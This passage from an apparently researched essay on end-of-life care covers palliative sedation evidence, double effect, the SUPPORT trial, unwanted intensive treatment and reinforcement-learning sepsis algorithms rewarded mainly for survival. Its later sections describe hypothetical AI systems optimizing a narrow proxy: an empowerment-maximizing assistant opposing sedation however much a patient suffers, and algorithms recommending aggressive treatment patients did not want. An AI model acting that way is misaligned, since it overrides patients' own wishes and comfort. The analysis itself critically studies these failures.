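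Except in emergencies, doctors should generally start with light sedation. They deepen the sedation if it fails or clearly won't work in time, and consider continuous deep sedation when neither intermittent nor continuous light sedation gives enough relief. The usual drug is midazolam, and the first dose for deep sedation is two to four times the dose for light sedation. Staff check at least every 20 minutes until the patient is comfortable.

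A patient who can make decisions must give informed consent, except in an unexpected emergency. If she can't decide, her doctors should consider her advance directive, then any wishes she has expressed, or ask her representative or family what she would want. If there is no record of her wishes and no representative, the default is comfort care in her best interest, including sedation if necessary.

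The framework sets no limit on the patient's life expectancy. Continuous deep sedation is generally for the final stage of life, but the experts couldn't agree on when that stage begins. A deeply sedated person can't drink, so someone with several weeks to live would die sooner for lack of fluids, though someone with a day to live is unlikely to. Surges and colleagues therefore treat artificial hydration as a separate decision.

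These recommendations record agreement among specialists, 66 of whom completed the first round of voting and 59 the second. That agreement can't establish whether sedation shortens life.

### Does sedation shorten life?

*Palliative Sedation in End-of-Life Care and Survival* (Maltoni, Scarpi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 11 studies of people with terminal cancer. Ten of them covered 1,807 consecutive patients, of whom 621 received sedation. Median survival ranged from 7 to 36.5 days among sedated patients and from 4 to 39.5 days among unsedated patients. No study found a significant difference, and in five the sedated patients tended to live slightly longer.

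The eleventh study, by Maltoni's own group, had a better design. It compared 267 sedated hospice patients with others of similar age, sex, reason for admission and ability to function. It also found no significant difference.

Beller and colleagues (2015) reached a similar result in a Cochrane review, *Palliative pharmacological sedation for terminally ill adults*. They found 14 studies of 4,167 people, 1,137 of them sedated. Survival didn't differ significantly between sedated and unsedated people in any of the 13 studies that measured it. None of the 14 measured quality of life, even though the purpose of sedation is to relieve suffering.

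Later studies had similar results. *Sedation at the end of life* covered 2,414 patients in Austrian palliative care units, 502 of whom received sedation, and found no significant difference in survival. However, it describes this as a rough estimate that can neither prove nor rule out a life-shortening effect. Barathi and Chandra (2013), in *Palliative sedation and survival time*, note that some studies do report shorter survival, and that results depend partly on how researchers count survival time.

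None of these studies was a randomized trial. To randomize patients to sedation or no sedation, researchers would have to leave some in unbearable distress without the only treatment likely to relieve it. They could ethically randomize patients between two methods of sedation, but that wouldn't show how long they would have lived without it.

Without randomization, the main problem is that doctors tend to sedate the people who are closest to death. Imagine 100 patients, half of whom will die in 2 days and half in 20, and suppose sedation has no effect on survival. Doctors sedate 40 of the 50 who are about to die, because their symptoms are worst, and only 5 of the others. The average survival is then:

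sedated: (40 × 2 + 5 × 20) ÷ 45 = 4 days

not sedated: (10 × 2 + 45 × 20) ÷ 55 = 16.7 days

A harmless drug appears to shorten survival by almost 13 days. Researchers can correct for this error only if they know how close each patient was to death before sedation began.

In a Spanish hospital study, *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription*, patients lived for a median of 30 hours after starting sedation if their regular doctor had prescribed it and 17 hours if an on-call doctor had. The researchers think the on-call doctors were often treating people who were deteriorating rapidly, especially people struggling to breathe, so the treatment they gave probably wasn't deadlier.

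Most of the studies in Maltoni and colleagues' review counted survival from admission, which can bias the comparison in the other direction. There is little time to start sedation in a patient who dies on her first day, so the sedated group contains more people who lived long enough to receive it. Counting from admission also makes a small loss of survival time hard to detect. If sedation shortens a patient's survival from 20 days to 19, a study of a hundred patients with very different illnesses will probably miss it.

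I think the evidence makes it unlikely that sedation by specialists greatly shortens the lives of people who are already close to death, but it can't rule out a loss of hours or a day or two. The evidence is weakest for continuous deep sedation, because Maltoni and colleagues found no study that compared it with no sedation. Barry, Brodrick and colleagues (2025) write in *Palliative sedation at the end of life* that "appropriate and proportionate" sedation does not hasten death. That claim is stronger than these studies justify, and by limiting it to "appropriate" sedation they exclude the overdoses most likely to do harm.

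### Do opioids shorten life?

Opioids such as morphine raise a similar worry because large doses can slow breathing. They treat pain and breathlessness, and Surges and colleagues advise doctors not to use them for sedation.

The most relevant evidence for the woman comes from *Safety of benzodiazepines and opioids in very severe respiratory disease* (Ekström et al., 2014), a Swedish study of 2,249 people with severe chronic lung disease who were starting long-term oxygen. People who took the equivalent of up to 30 mg of oral morphine a day died at nearly the same rate as people who took no opioids. At higher doses, the death rate was 21% higher.

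Those higher doses may have done some harm. But doctors also raise the dose as patients get worse, so the figure has the same problem as the comparisons of sedated and unsedated patients. The result for low doses is reassuring, and fear of shortening the woman's life would be a poor reason to leave her breathless.

### Double effect

Many doctors and philosophers think it can be right to give a drug to relieve suffering even if it shortens life a little. They often appeal to the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

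A doctor who gives morphine for breathlessness can meet all of these conditions, because she wants the patient to breathe comfortably and would be just as pleased if the patient lived longer. Giving a lethal injection can't meet them, because the injection ends the suffering by killing the patient.

Maltoni and colleagues argue that sedation doesn't need this defence, since it doesn't shorten life when doctors use it correctly. They cite a study by Morita and colleagues in which sedation might have shortened survival in only 3.9% of sedated patients.

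But that reply concerns only the length of her life. Continuous deep sedation ends the patient's conscious life, even if her body lives just as long. She won't speak to her daughter again or know that her daughter is there. The doctor intends her to be unconscious, because that is how the treatment works. If permanent unconsciousness is a harm, the doctor is using a harm as the means to relief, which the doctrine forbids.

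A defender can answer that unconsciousness doesn't harm someone whose remaining hours would contain only suffering, just as it doesn't harm someone during surgery. This is a good answer, but it makes the difference from euthanasia harder to explain. If those hours would contain nothing good for her, dying at the start of them wouldn't deprive her of anything good.

Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, criticized the association's earlier framework for not adequately justifying the distinction between palliative sedation and euthanasia, partly because it overlooked an ambiguity in the word "intention". If intention covers only the final goal, a doctor who performs euthanasia may, like one who sedates, intend only relief. If it also covers the means, the doctor who sedates intends unconsciousness and the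 doctor who performs euthanasia intends death. On this second reading the difference is real, because a doctor can stop a sedative and let the patient wake but can't reverse a death, though it matters less when nobody plans to wake the patient.

### How do the measures score an unconscious week?

Suppose that in her last week at home, the woman has breathlessness that lighter treatment can't relieve. She will live for seven days whether or not her doctors sedate her deeply.

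Her empowerment at home is 4 bits a month. Counting a week as a quarter of a month, she has 1 bit-month for the week if she stays awake and 0 if she is unconscious, so sedation reduces her total for comfort care from 16 to 15. If the breathlessness left her only one yes-or-no choice, she would still have 0.25 bit-months awake. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore oppose deep sedation for as long as she could control anything, however much she suffered. It would also have no preference between deep sedation and euthanasia at the start of the week, because both leave her with 0 bits from then on.

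The QALY comparison depends on the weights given to a week awake and a week unconscious. The table gives each week's value in days of full health, which is its weight multiplied by seven.

| Weight of the week awake | Awake | Unconscious, if the weight is 0 | Unconscious, if the weight is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 days | 0 days | −1.4 days |
| −0.1 | −0.7 days | 0 days | −1.4 days |
| −0.567 (worst state in the UK value set) | −4.0 days | 0 days | −1.4 days |

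If unconsciousness has a weight of 0, the same as being dead, a week under sedation is better than a week awake whenever the week awake would be worse than being dead. If unconsciousness has a weight of −0.2, sedation is better only when the week awake would have a weight below −0.2.

The EQ-5D questionnaire isn't much help in choosing between these weights. A nurse filling it in for an unconscious patient would describe someone bedridden but without pain or anxiety, a state with a weight close to 0 in the old British value set. But the people who valued that state were imagining being awake in it. Many people in the Seattle study rated a permanent coma as worse than death, which suggests a negative weight, though some may have been picturing years in a coma rather than a week.

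If unconsciousness has a weight of 0, the QALY total is the same whether the sedated woman dies after one day or seven. The simple sum of bits doesn't change either. On both measures, the whole loss occurs when she loses consciousness, so the findings of the survival studies don't affect it. Those findings still matter to a patient who values being alive even while unconscious, and to a doctor who may not lawfully end a life.

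The ICECAP Supportive Care Measure can also favour staying awake, although it measures suffering directly. Under the combined German weights, an unconscious patient who no longer suffers but has the lowest level on the five other headings would score about 0.15. She would score higher awake and in constant distress if she still had some choice, love or dignity. To score her while unconscious, someone would have to decide whether she still has love and support if, for example, her daughter is at her bedside.

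### When a lighter dose restores control

A defender of empowerment can point out that deep sedation is the exception. Most people with pain or breathlessness need much less medicine, and relief often lets them do more. A woman too breathless to finish a sentence might be able to talk to her family after a small dose of morphine. An empowerment assistant would give her the morphine, as would anyone who cared only about her comfort.

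The next table gives invented scores for the woman at increasing doses.

| Treatment | Bits a month | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | 1 | −0.4 |
| Low dose | 3 | 0.1 |
| Higher dose | 2 | 0.3 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 0 |

The low dose scores higher than no relief on both measures. The higher dose makes the patient more comfortable but drowsier, so it scores higher than the low dose in QALYs but not in empowerment. If neither dose worked, deep sedation would score highest of the options in QALYs, even though it would leave her with the least empowerment.

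Temporary sedation can also raise empowerment. Suppose exhaustion has reduced her empowerment to 1 bit, and two days of sedation would let her recover to 4 bits for the other 28 days of the month. She would then have 28/30 × 4 ≈ 3.7 bit-months instead of 1. An assistant would accept the two lost days if it looked a month ahead, but not if it looked only a day ahead.

So the reply holds for much ordinary care, and the recommendation to try light sedation first is also consistent with empowerment. This consistency ends when a patient's suffering continues at every dose that leaves them able to act, which is when doctors consider continuous deep sedation.

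### Would patients rather be alert or comfortable?

Steinhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Factors considered important at the end of life*, surveyed seriously ill patients, bereaved relatives, doctors and other care providers in the United States. Among the patients, 92% thought it important to be mentally aware, compared with 65% of the doctors. A doctor who followed her own priorities might therefore sedate some patients more deeply than they would like.

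But when the patients ranked several aspects of a good death, freedom from pain came first, ahead of mental awareness. Neither answer shows how much pain a particular person would accept to stay alert. The Pennsylvania hospital patients dreaded constant confusion more than constant moderate pain, which suggests that many would accept some pain to stay alert. But they weren't rating the kind of suffering that leads doctors to offer deep sedation.

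With intermittent sedation, the woman doesn't have to decide this in advance. Her doctors can stop the midazolam half an hour to two hours before she is due to wake, depending on how they give it. Once awake, she can tell them whether she wants to be more alert or go back to sleep.

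## Why has medicine given life-prolonging treatment that patients did not want?

A patient can't refuse a treatment that nobody discusses with her. Around 1990, doctors in American teaching hospitals often didn't know what their seriously ill patients wanted. A large trial tried to give doctors this information, but it made almost no difference to the treatment patients received.

### The SUPPORT study

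*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported on SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 adults in five of these hospitals. All the patients had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months.

The researchers spent two years observing 4,301 patients without intervening. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, the attempt to restart a stopped heart). Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Among patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. According to their families, half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

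Over the next two years, the researchers tried to improve care for 2,652 patients and compared them with 2,152 others, randomly assigning doctors to the two groups by specialty. Doctors in the first group received forecasts of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely outcome of CPR, and likely disability after two months. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the doctor to find out what the patient wanted, encourage pain control and help with planning.

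The table compares the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Ratio, helped group to usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when) | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge of wishes about CPR | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, ventilated or comatose before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
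| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

Every confidence interval includes 1. The result for doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes comes close to showing an improvement, so the nurses may have conveyed some of those wishes. But the doctors didn't write orders any earlier, and their patients spent about as long in intensive care and, if anything, had slightly worse pain.

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, collected 11 explanations for the intervention's failure and examined ten of them. They considered, for example, whether doctors ignored the nurses too easily, whether the approach was too polite, and whether it started too late in each illness. They concluded that none of the ten explanations was adequate. Several of the reviewers had worked on SUPPORT, so they weren't neutral judges of its design. A few small faults together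 might also explain more than any one of them does.

The remaining explanation is that SUPPORT was wrong to try to change care by improving individual patients' decisions. If hospital routines determine most of the care patients receive, a better-informed decision has little effect. Connors and colleagues themselves suspected that more communication "may be inadequate to change established practices".

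### How common is intensive treatment near death?

Newer figures suggest that the problem persists despite many attempts to solve it. *Contemporary Patterns of End-of-Life Care Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Advanced Cancer* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covered 33,744 Americans aged 66 or over who died of cancer between 2014 and 2019. In the last month of life, 45% had at least one sign of potentially aggressive care, such as a stay in intensive care, more than one emergency visit or hospital admission, or cancer drugs in the final two weeks. The share hardly changed over those years, although professional guidelines were recommending earlier palliative care.

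A review of cancer patients in intensive care, *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis*, gives figures of up to 70% for the last 30 days of life, based on only a few studies. In those studies, families of patients who had intensive treatment rated the quality of the death lower.

These percentages don't measure how much of the treatment was unwanted. Kwon and colleagues had insurance claims but no record of what patients preferred. They also started from each death and looked back, which makes treatment look worse than it did at the time. Suppose doctors admit 100 people with cancer to intensive care, and 60 recover while 40 die within a month. A study of deaths would include only those 40, and their treatment would seem pointless, even though nobody knew beforehand which patients would die.

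### How often do orders match wishes?

Sviri and colleagues' review of very old intensive-care patients cites a study in which patients' wishes agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

In *Failure to Engage Hospitalized Elderly Patients and Their Families*, Heyland, Barwich and colleagues (2013) interviewed 278 patients in 12 Canadian hospitals a few days after admission. The patients' average age was 80. Immediately after each interview, a nurse checked the patient's record for orders about life support. The researchers could compare an order with a stated preference for 199 patients, and the two matched for about 60 of them. The gap was widest for comfort care. Although 56 patients wanted only that, just 9 had an order for it.

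A summary table in Sviri and colleagues' review describes Heyland and colleagues' finding as low agreement between preferences and "delivered care". But Heyland and colleagues looked at orders on one day, not at the care patients received. Only nine of the 278 patients died during that hospital stay, so most of the orders about resuscitation probably never took effect. Their scale also had several steps between full treatment and comfort care alone. A patient who wanted full treatment without CPR, but whose recorded order was to try treatment and switch to comfort care if it failed, could count as a mismatch, though the difference might never matter to her.

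At least 47 of these patients wanted comfort but had some other order, which put them in real danger of getting treatment they had refused. This does not mean that 70% of these patients actually got such treatment.

*Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) linked the preferences of 5,373 older Americans to the treatment shown in their later insurance records. About 69% would refuse life-prolonging treatment whether they were in severe pain or severely disabled, and 9.9% would accept it in either case. The two groups had similar numbers of hospital stays, intensive-care visits and life-prolonging treatments, but those who would accept treatment had higher odds of dying in hospital.

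This is weaker evidence that wishes don't matter than it looks, because such treatments were rare, at about 0.03 per person a year, which makes a difference hard to detect. Among the 1,564 people who died, the results for the last year of life are compatible with the willing group getting anywhere from a quarter fewer treatments than the refusing group to twice as many. The questions also described imaginary illnesses, and many people probably never faced the choices they were asked about.

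### Treatment as the default

The best-supported cause of unwanted treatment is that hospitals treat unless someone says otherwise. In most hospitals, a patient with no order on file will receive CPR if her heart stops. Heyland and colleagues found 77 patients who had stated a preference but had no order. Only 12 of them wanted everything done, including CPR, but all 77 would have received CPR by default if their hearts had stopped.

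A good argument for resuscitating by default is that someone who survives an unwanted resuscitation can refuse the next one, while a death for lack of a wanted one is irreversible. For these 77 patients, the default does less harm than the opposite rule if withholding a wanted resuscitation is more than 65 ÷ 12 = 5.4 times as bad as giving an unwanted one. Many people would accept that ratio. The same reasoning favours keeping options open when nobody knows what a person wants.

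But hospital staff could have learned what these patients wanted, because the patients told an interviewer when asked. Only about a quarter of all patients in the study said that anyone had asked on admission about earlier discussions or written plans, although nearly half had a written plan. Prolonging life by default makes sense in an emergency, but the default stayed in place for days, during which a short conversation could have replaced it.

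Treatment that starts by default is hard to stop. Sviri and colleagues report that doctors find withdrawing a ventilator more disturbing than withholding one, although most ethicists and intensive-care doctors see no moral difference between the two. In a study of 24 Canadian intensive-care units, advance directives did little to limit treatment for patients aged 80 or over, or to shorten the time before they died.

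### Late conversations and hopeful forecasts

Doctors and patients often do not discuss the end of life until it is near. Medicare began paying for planning conversations in 2016, but Kwon and colleagues found that only about 10% of patients had one, usually in the month of death. In Heyland's study, only 20% of patients said that, before they came to hospital, a doctor had told them they might have limited time left.

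Optimism is one reason for the delay, because a doctor who expects a patient to live another year sees no hurry to talk. Kwon and colleagues suspect that new cancer drugs have made this worse, because a few patients do very well on them and nobody can be sure which patients will. Aggressive care was most common in lung cancer, where many of the new drugs had appeared. It was also about 13 percentage points less common among people who lived 6 to 18 months after diagnosis than among those who died sooner, perhaps because those who lived longer had more time to talk.

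Better forecasts alone probably won't solve the problem, though. SUPPORT gave doctors statistical forecasts, but their patients still spent as long in intensive care.

### Payment and survival statistics

American payment rules make comfort care harder to arrange. Medicare pays about $80 to $86 for half an hour of planning, which may not seem worth the paperwork. It covers hospice care only for patients who give up treatment aimed at a cure. Hospices also receive a fixed daily amount per patient, which gives them a reason to avoid cancer patients with expensive needs.

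Kwon and colleagues suggest these rules as likely causes but didn't test them. Payment can't be the whole explanation, because Canadian hospitals, which work mostly within fixed budgets, had the same mismatch between patients' wishes and their medical orders.

Survival statistics could also encourage unwanted treatment. If a surgical unit's published record counts deaths within 30 days of an operation, its staff have a reason to keep a dying patient alive until day 31. The evidence that they do so is weak. *Impact of Public Reporting of 30-day Mortality on Timing of Death after Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Hua, Scales and colleagues, 2017) compared Massachusetts, which published 30-day death rates, with New York, which also counted later deaths in hospital. It found no sign that deaths in Massachusetts rose after day 30. This is reassuring about heart surgery in one state, but it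 doesn't rule out a subtler effect, such as a surgeon delaying a conversation about stopping treatment.

### Do families insist on treatment?

Doctors often say that relatives demand every possible treatment, and some do. Sviri and colleagues describe a survey of 7,498 intensive-care staff in 24 countries, in which more than 70% reported conflicts at work. About a quarter of these conflicts were between staff and relatives.

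Family demands may explain some of the hardest cases, but they can't explain the general pattern of unwanted treatment, because most relatives seem to want much the same as patients. In Heyland's study, 14.7% of family members wanted every possible measure including CPR, compared with 11.9% of patients. In 22 intensive-care units, relatives of patients aged 80 or over rated comfort as most important and preserving life at all costs as least important. Even so, about 30% of those patients had life-prolonging treatment for more than a week, and half of that group died in hospital.

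### Feeding tubes in advanced dementia

People with advanced dementia often stop eating or have trouble swallowing. For years, many doctors put feeding tubes through the wall of the abdomen into these patients' stomachs, expecting this to prevent starvation, pneumonia and pressure sores.

No randomized trial has shown that tube feeding works for people with severe dementia. The Cochrane review *Enteral tube feeding for people with severe dementia* (Davies and colleagues, 2021) found 14 studies, none randomized, and no good evidence that tubes lengthen life. People with tubes may also get more pressure sores. The largest relevant American study, *Does Feeding Tube Insertion and Its Timing Improve Survival?* (Teno, Gozalo and colleagues, 2012), followed more than 36,000 nursing-home residents with advanced cognitive impairment. Neither having a tube nor getting it earlier was associated with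 longer survival. Doctors may have chosen sicker people for tubes, which would hide a benefit, but a large benefit would be hard to miss in a group of that size.

Tube feeding persisted partly because it seemed to solve a visible problem. A nurse can record the calories that go through a tube, and a family can see that someone is feeding their mother. Careful feeding by hand takes much more staff time and may deliver less food, but it lets the person taste food and have company, which don't appear on a chart. As far as anyone can tell, these patients gave up some comfort without living longer, which is a different failure from pursuing survival at the expense of comfort.

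Doctors eventually used feeding tubes less often in patients with advanced dementia. Susan Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Tube Feeding in US Nursing Home Residents With Advanced Dementia, 2000–2014*, found that the share of residents who received a tube after losing the ability to feed themselves fell from 11.7% in 2000 to 5.7% in 2014.

### Can comfort care lengthen life?

GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, complained 15 years after SUPPORT that many people in medicine still thought they had to choose between palliative and life-prolonging care. A trial published in 2010 challenged that assumption.

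Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, randomly assigned 151 newly diagnosed patients to ordinary cancer treatment, either alone or with regular meetings with a palliative-care team. After 12 weeks, the palliative-care group scored 98.0 on a quality-of-life scale that runs to 136, compared with 91.5 for the others, and 16% had symptoms of depression, compared with 38%. Fewer of them had aggressive care at the end of life (33% against 54%), but their median survival was longer (11.6 months against 8.9).

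Nobody knows why they lived longer. Less depression might have helped, and so might avoiding chemotherapy that did more harm than good in the last weeks. It could also have been luck, since the trial was fairly small and its main purpose was to measure quality of life.

Later results on survival are mixed. In *Early Versus Delayed Initiation of Concurrent Palliative Oncology Care*, Bakitas and colleagues (2015) compared palliative care that started soon after a diagnosis of advanced cancer with care that started three months later. After a year, 63% of the early group and 48% of the delayed group were alive, but quality of life was about the same in both groups. In a Belgian trial of 186 patients by Vanbutsele and colleagues (2018), early palliative care improved quality of life but not survival. Haun and colleagues (2017) combined the available trials in a Cochrane review, *Early palliative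 care for adults with advanced cancer*, and found a small improvement in quality of life, but the result for survival was too uncertain to show whether early palliative care lengthens life.

The evidence that early palliative care improves quality of life is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds months. But these trials give no evidence that it shortens life, so many people with cancer do not have to choose between length and quality of life until late in the illness. Even a measure that counted only survival would give no reason to reject early palliative care. The woman with lung disease has a harder choice because the ventilator in her example adds 20 months.

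### Patients who get too little treatment

Other patients get less treatment than they want or could benefit from. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of 11 intensive-care units in seven European countries, where staff were more likely to refuse admission the older the patient was. The difference in death rates between admitted and refused patients was greatest among people over 65. Some of those older patients were refused as "too well", for instance because fluids had improved their blood pressure. They died at a much higher rate than younger people refused for the same reason.

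Sviri and colleagues warn that "do not resuscitate" sometimes turns into "do not care", with staff avoiding patients who need more attention.

Disabled people have particular reason to worry about this. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American doctors, 82% of whom thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Many severely disabled people disagree, as the surveys of locked-in patients showed. A doctor who holds this view might suggest comfort care for a disabled patient with pneumonia when they would suggest antibiotics and a ventilator for anyone else.

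Falling rates of treatment are therefore hard to interpret. *Decreasing admissions in older and increasing mortality in younger patients* found that intensive-care admissions of people aged 80 or over in Germany dropped by 24% between 2011 and 2022. This could mean that doctors listened more carefully to older patients, or that they had fewer beds and gave them to younger ones.

A hospital that made comfort its default instead of treatment would also fail the 12 people in Heyland's study who had no order and wanted everything done. Fekete and colleagues point out that many patients who have chemotherapy for incurable cancer expect too much from it. That is a reason to explain the likely result, but some patients will still want the treatment once they understand it.

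### How closely do hospitals resemble a system with one goal?

Hospitals keep good records of pulse, oxygen and survival but poorer records of distress. In SUPPORT, patients could spend ten days in intensive care in pain while none of the measures that the hospital routinely acted on showed a problem. An algorithm trained on such records would also have poorer information about distress.

Hospitals are a fair warning about any system that pursues what it can measure. Defaults, late conversations and hopeful forecasts were enough to bias hospitals towards survival, even if nobody believed that survival was all that mattered. SUPPORT also suggests that giving such a system information about a patient's wishes changes little unless those wishes can alter what it does next.

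The comparison has limits, because hospitals have several goals and the people who work in them can object. Intensive-care staff report moral distress when they have to prolong a patient's death, and they sometimes persuade their colleagues to stop. Even in the 1990s, staff limited life support before 70% of deaths, and only a quarter of the patients who died had received CPR, according to a survey of 131 American intensive-care units reported in *End-of-Life Care for Critically Ill Patients* (1999). Sviri and colleagues report that such limits have become more common over time. Some patients survive after their treatment is limited, so limiting treatment doesn't always mean deciding that the patient will die.

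National practice can change within a few years. *Decreased aggressive care at the end of life among advanced cancer patients* reports that in South Korea, the share of people with advanced cancer who received CPR in their last month fell from 13.2% in 2012 to 10.4% in 2018, and the share in intensive care fell from 15.2% to 11.1%. Use of inpatient hospices rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 26.6% in 2018. Chemotherapy declined more slowly, and nearly a third of patients still had it in their last month.

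There has been less progress in bringing comfort care to patients on machines. *Analyzing the use of specialized palliative care in intensive care unit patients* counted almost 500,000 cases of long-term ventilation in Germany from 2019 to 2022. About 39% of these patients died, but hospitals billed for specialist palliative care in only 1.4% of cases. Ordinary intensive-care staff also relieve pain and breathlessness without billing for it separately, so comfort care must be more common than this figure suggests. Still, a German patient like the woman with lung disease would be unlikely to meet a palliative-care specialist after she went on the ventilator.

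## What do treatment algorithms learn when survival is the main reward?

Researchers also use hospital records to train algorithms that recommend treatment. Unlike hospital staff, an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning selects actions only to earn the highest total reward. In the early systems for intensive care, that reward came mostly or entirely from survival.

### Learning from old records

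*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) trained an algorithm on the records of 17,898 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The state at each step is a list of 48 figures, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and heart rate. The action is a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose has five levels, including none, so there are 25 possible actions.

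The largest reward comes at the end, when the patient has survived or died. To decide how much credit an earlier dose deserves, the algorithm uses a rule that links each step to the next one:

value of a dose = reward now + γ × value of the best dose at the next step

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. If a dose could lead to several states, the algorithm averages their values, weighted by probability. Suppose survival is worth +15 and death −15, and three in four patients survive after a certain final dose. That dose is worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 15 = 7.5. If it is the best dose available in the patient's state at that point, a dose one step earlier that reliably leads to that state is worth 0.99 × 7.5 ≈ 7.4. By repeating this calculation, the algorithm can credit a dose on the first day for survival on the third.

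An algorithm that learns a computer game can try millions of bad moves. Trying random doses on patients would be unethical, so a medical algorithm learns only from what doctors did. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis system from Raghu's group that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Its reward penalized organ failure, and doctors had treated these patients aggressively, so aggressive treatment was associated with low rewards. The records had no similar patients who were left untreated, so the algorithm couldn't learn that such patients might do worse without treatment.

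### Why can't researchers simply test the result?

Researchers estimate how well the algorithm would have done from the same kind of records it learned from, because nobody can responsibly give patients the doses it recommends just to find out whether more survive.

One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to choose what the algorithm would choose. At every step, the researchers multiply the patient's weight by this ratio:

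probability that the algorithm chooses the recorded dose ÷ probability that doctors choose it

If the algorithm would choose the recorded dose 90% of the time and doctors chose it 30% of the time, the ratio of those probabilities is 3. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps, so a patient with that ratio at every step would get a weight of 3¹⁸, about 387 million. A few patients can therefore determine the result, even in a database of thousands. Researchers can rescale the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this introduces some bias.

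A simpler method is to check whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were close to those the algorithm recommended. In Raghu and colleagues' study, mortality was lowest at matching doses among moderately ill patients but not among the most severely ill, for whom the researchers caution against relying on the algorithm. Even when closer doses go with better survival, the comparison can mislead, because doctors choose doses for reasons that the records don't contain.

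### Survival rewards for sepsis

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommended fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. According to Riachi and colleagues, its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They point out that a reward with only two values can't express any other goal, such as a shorter stay in hospital.

Raghu's 2017 system also gave smaller rewards during treatment. Each additional point on a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure lowered the reward by 0.125, and a rise in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, lowered it by up to 2 per step. The final reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death. Even a rise from 0 to 24 on the organ-failure scale would subtract only 3, compared with the difference of 30 between survival and death. The researchers chose these amounts so that the intermediate rewards wouldn't outweigh survival.

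*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study of a narrower question. In septic shock, sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add another one, vasopressin. The study used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. Its reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the dose of norepinephrine.

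The resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients in the outside hospitals, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on about half as much norepinephrine as when doctors started it. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). These patients also had about half the odds of needing a kidney machine, but the same odds of needing a ventilator.

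This is an association in old records, and a randomized trial would be needed to show whether following the rule saves lives. The association with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave all components of the reward equal weight. They had no information about how well survivors could think or function later.

### What a survival reward leaves out

If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a patient who goes home well and one who leaves hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator both count as +100. An aggressive treatment that saves one more patient in a hundred but leaves ten others severely disabled raises the average reward by 2, the same as if it had disabled no one.

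The example patient shows that a survival reward also needn't measure how long people live. Raghu's system counts survival until the end of intensive care, and OVISS counts survival until the end of the hospital stay. Under either definition, the woman with lung disease counts as a survivor whether she goes home with comfort care and lives another four months or accepts long-term ventilation and eventually leaves hospital. Neither her distress nor the additional 20 months affects the reward.

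But suppose she tries the ventilator, then asks her doctors to stop it and dies in intensive care, as she expected. The algorithm receives −100, the same penalty it would receive if she had wanted every possible treatment and died because of a mistake.

Deaths among patients who chose comfort care can also distort what the algorithm learns about other patients. Comfort care isn't one of the 25 actions in a sepsis system, and it may appear in the records only as a low dose of fluid and vasopressors, followed by death. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients whose records look alike, half receive a high dose and half a low one, and 20 of those on the low dose have chosen comfort care.

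| Patients | Number | Deaths | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Low dose, wanted treatment | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| Low dose, chose comfort care | 20 | 20 | −100 |
| Everyone on the low dose | 100 | 36 | 28 |

In this example, 20% of the patients who wanted treatment died on the low dose, compared with 30% on the high dose. But an algorithm that can't tell which patients chose comfort care would recommend the high dose, because the average reward for that dose is 40, compared with 28 for the low dose. It would give unnecessarily aggressive treatment to people who never chose comfort care.

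This could happen often, because staff limit life support before many deaths in intensive care. Raghu and colleagues left out patients who received no intravenous fluid or had too much missing data, but they list no exclusion for patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The main OVISS article doesn't give a rule for such patients either.

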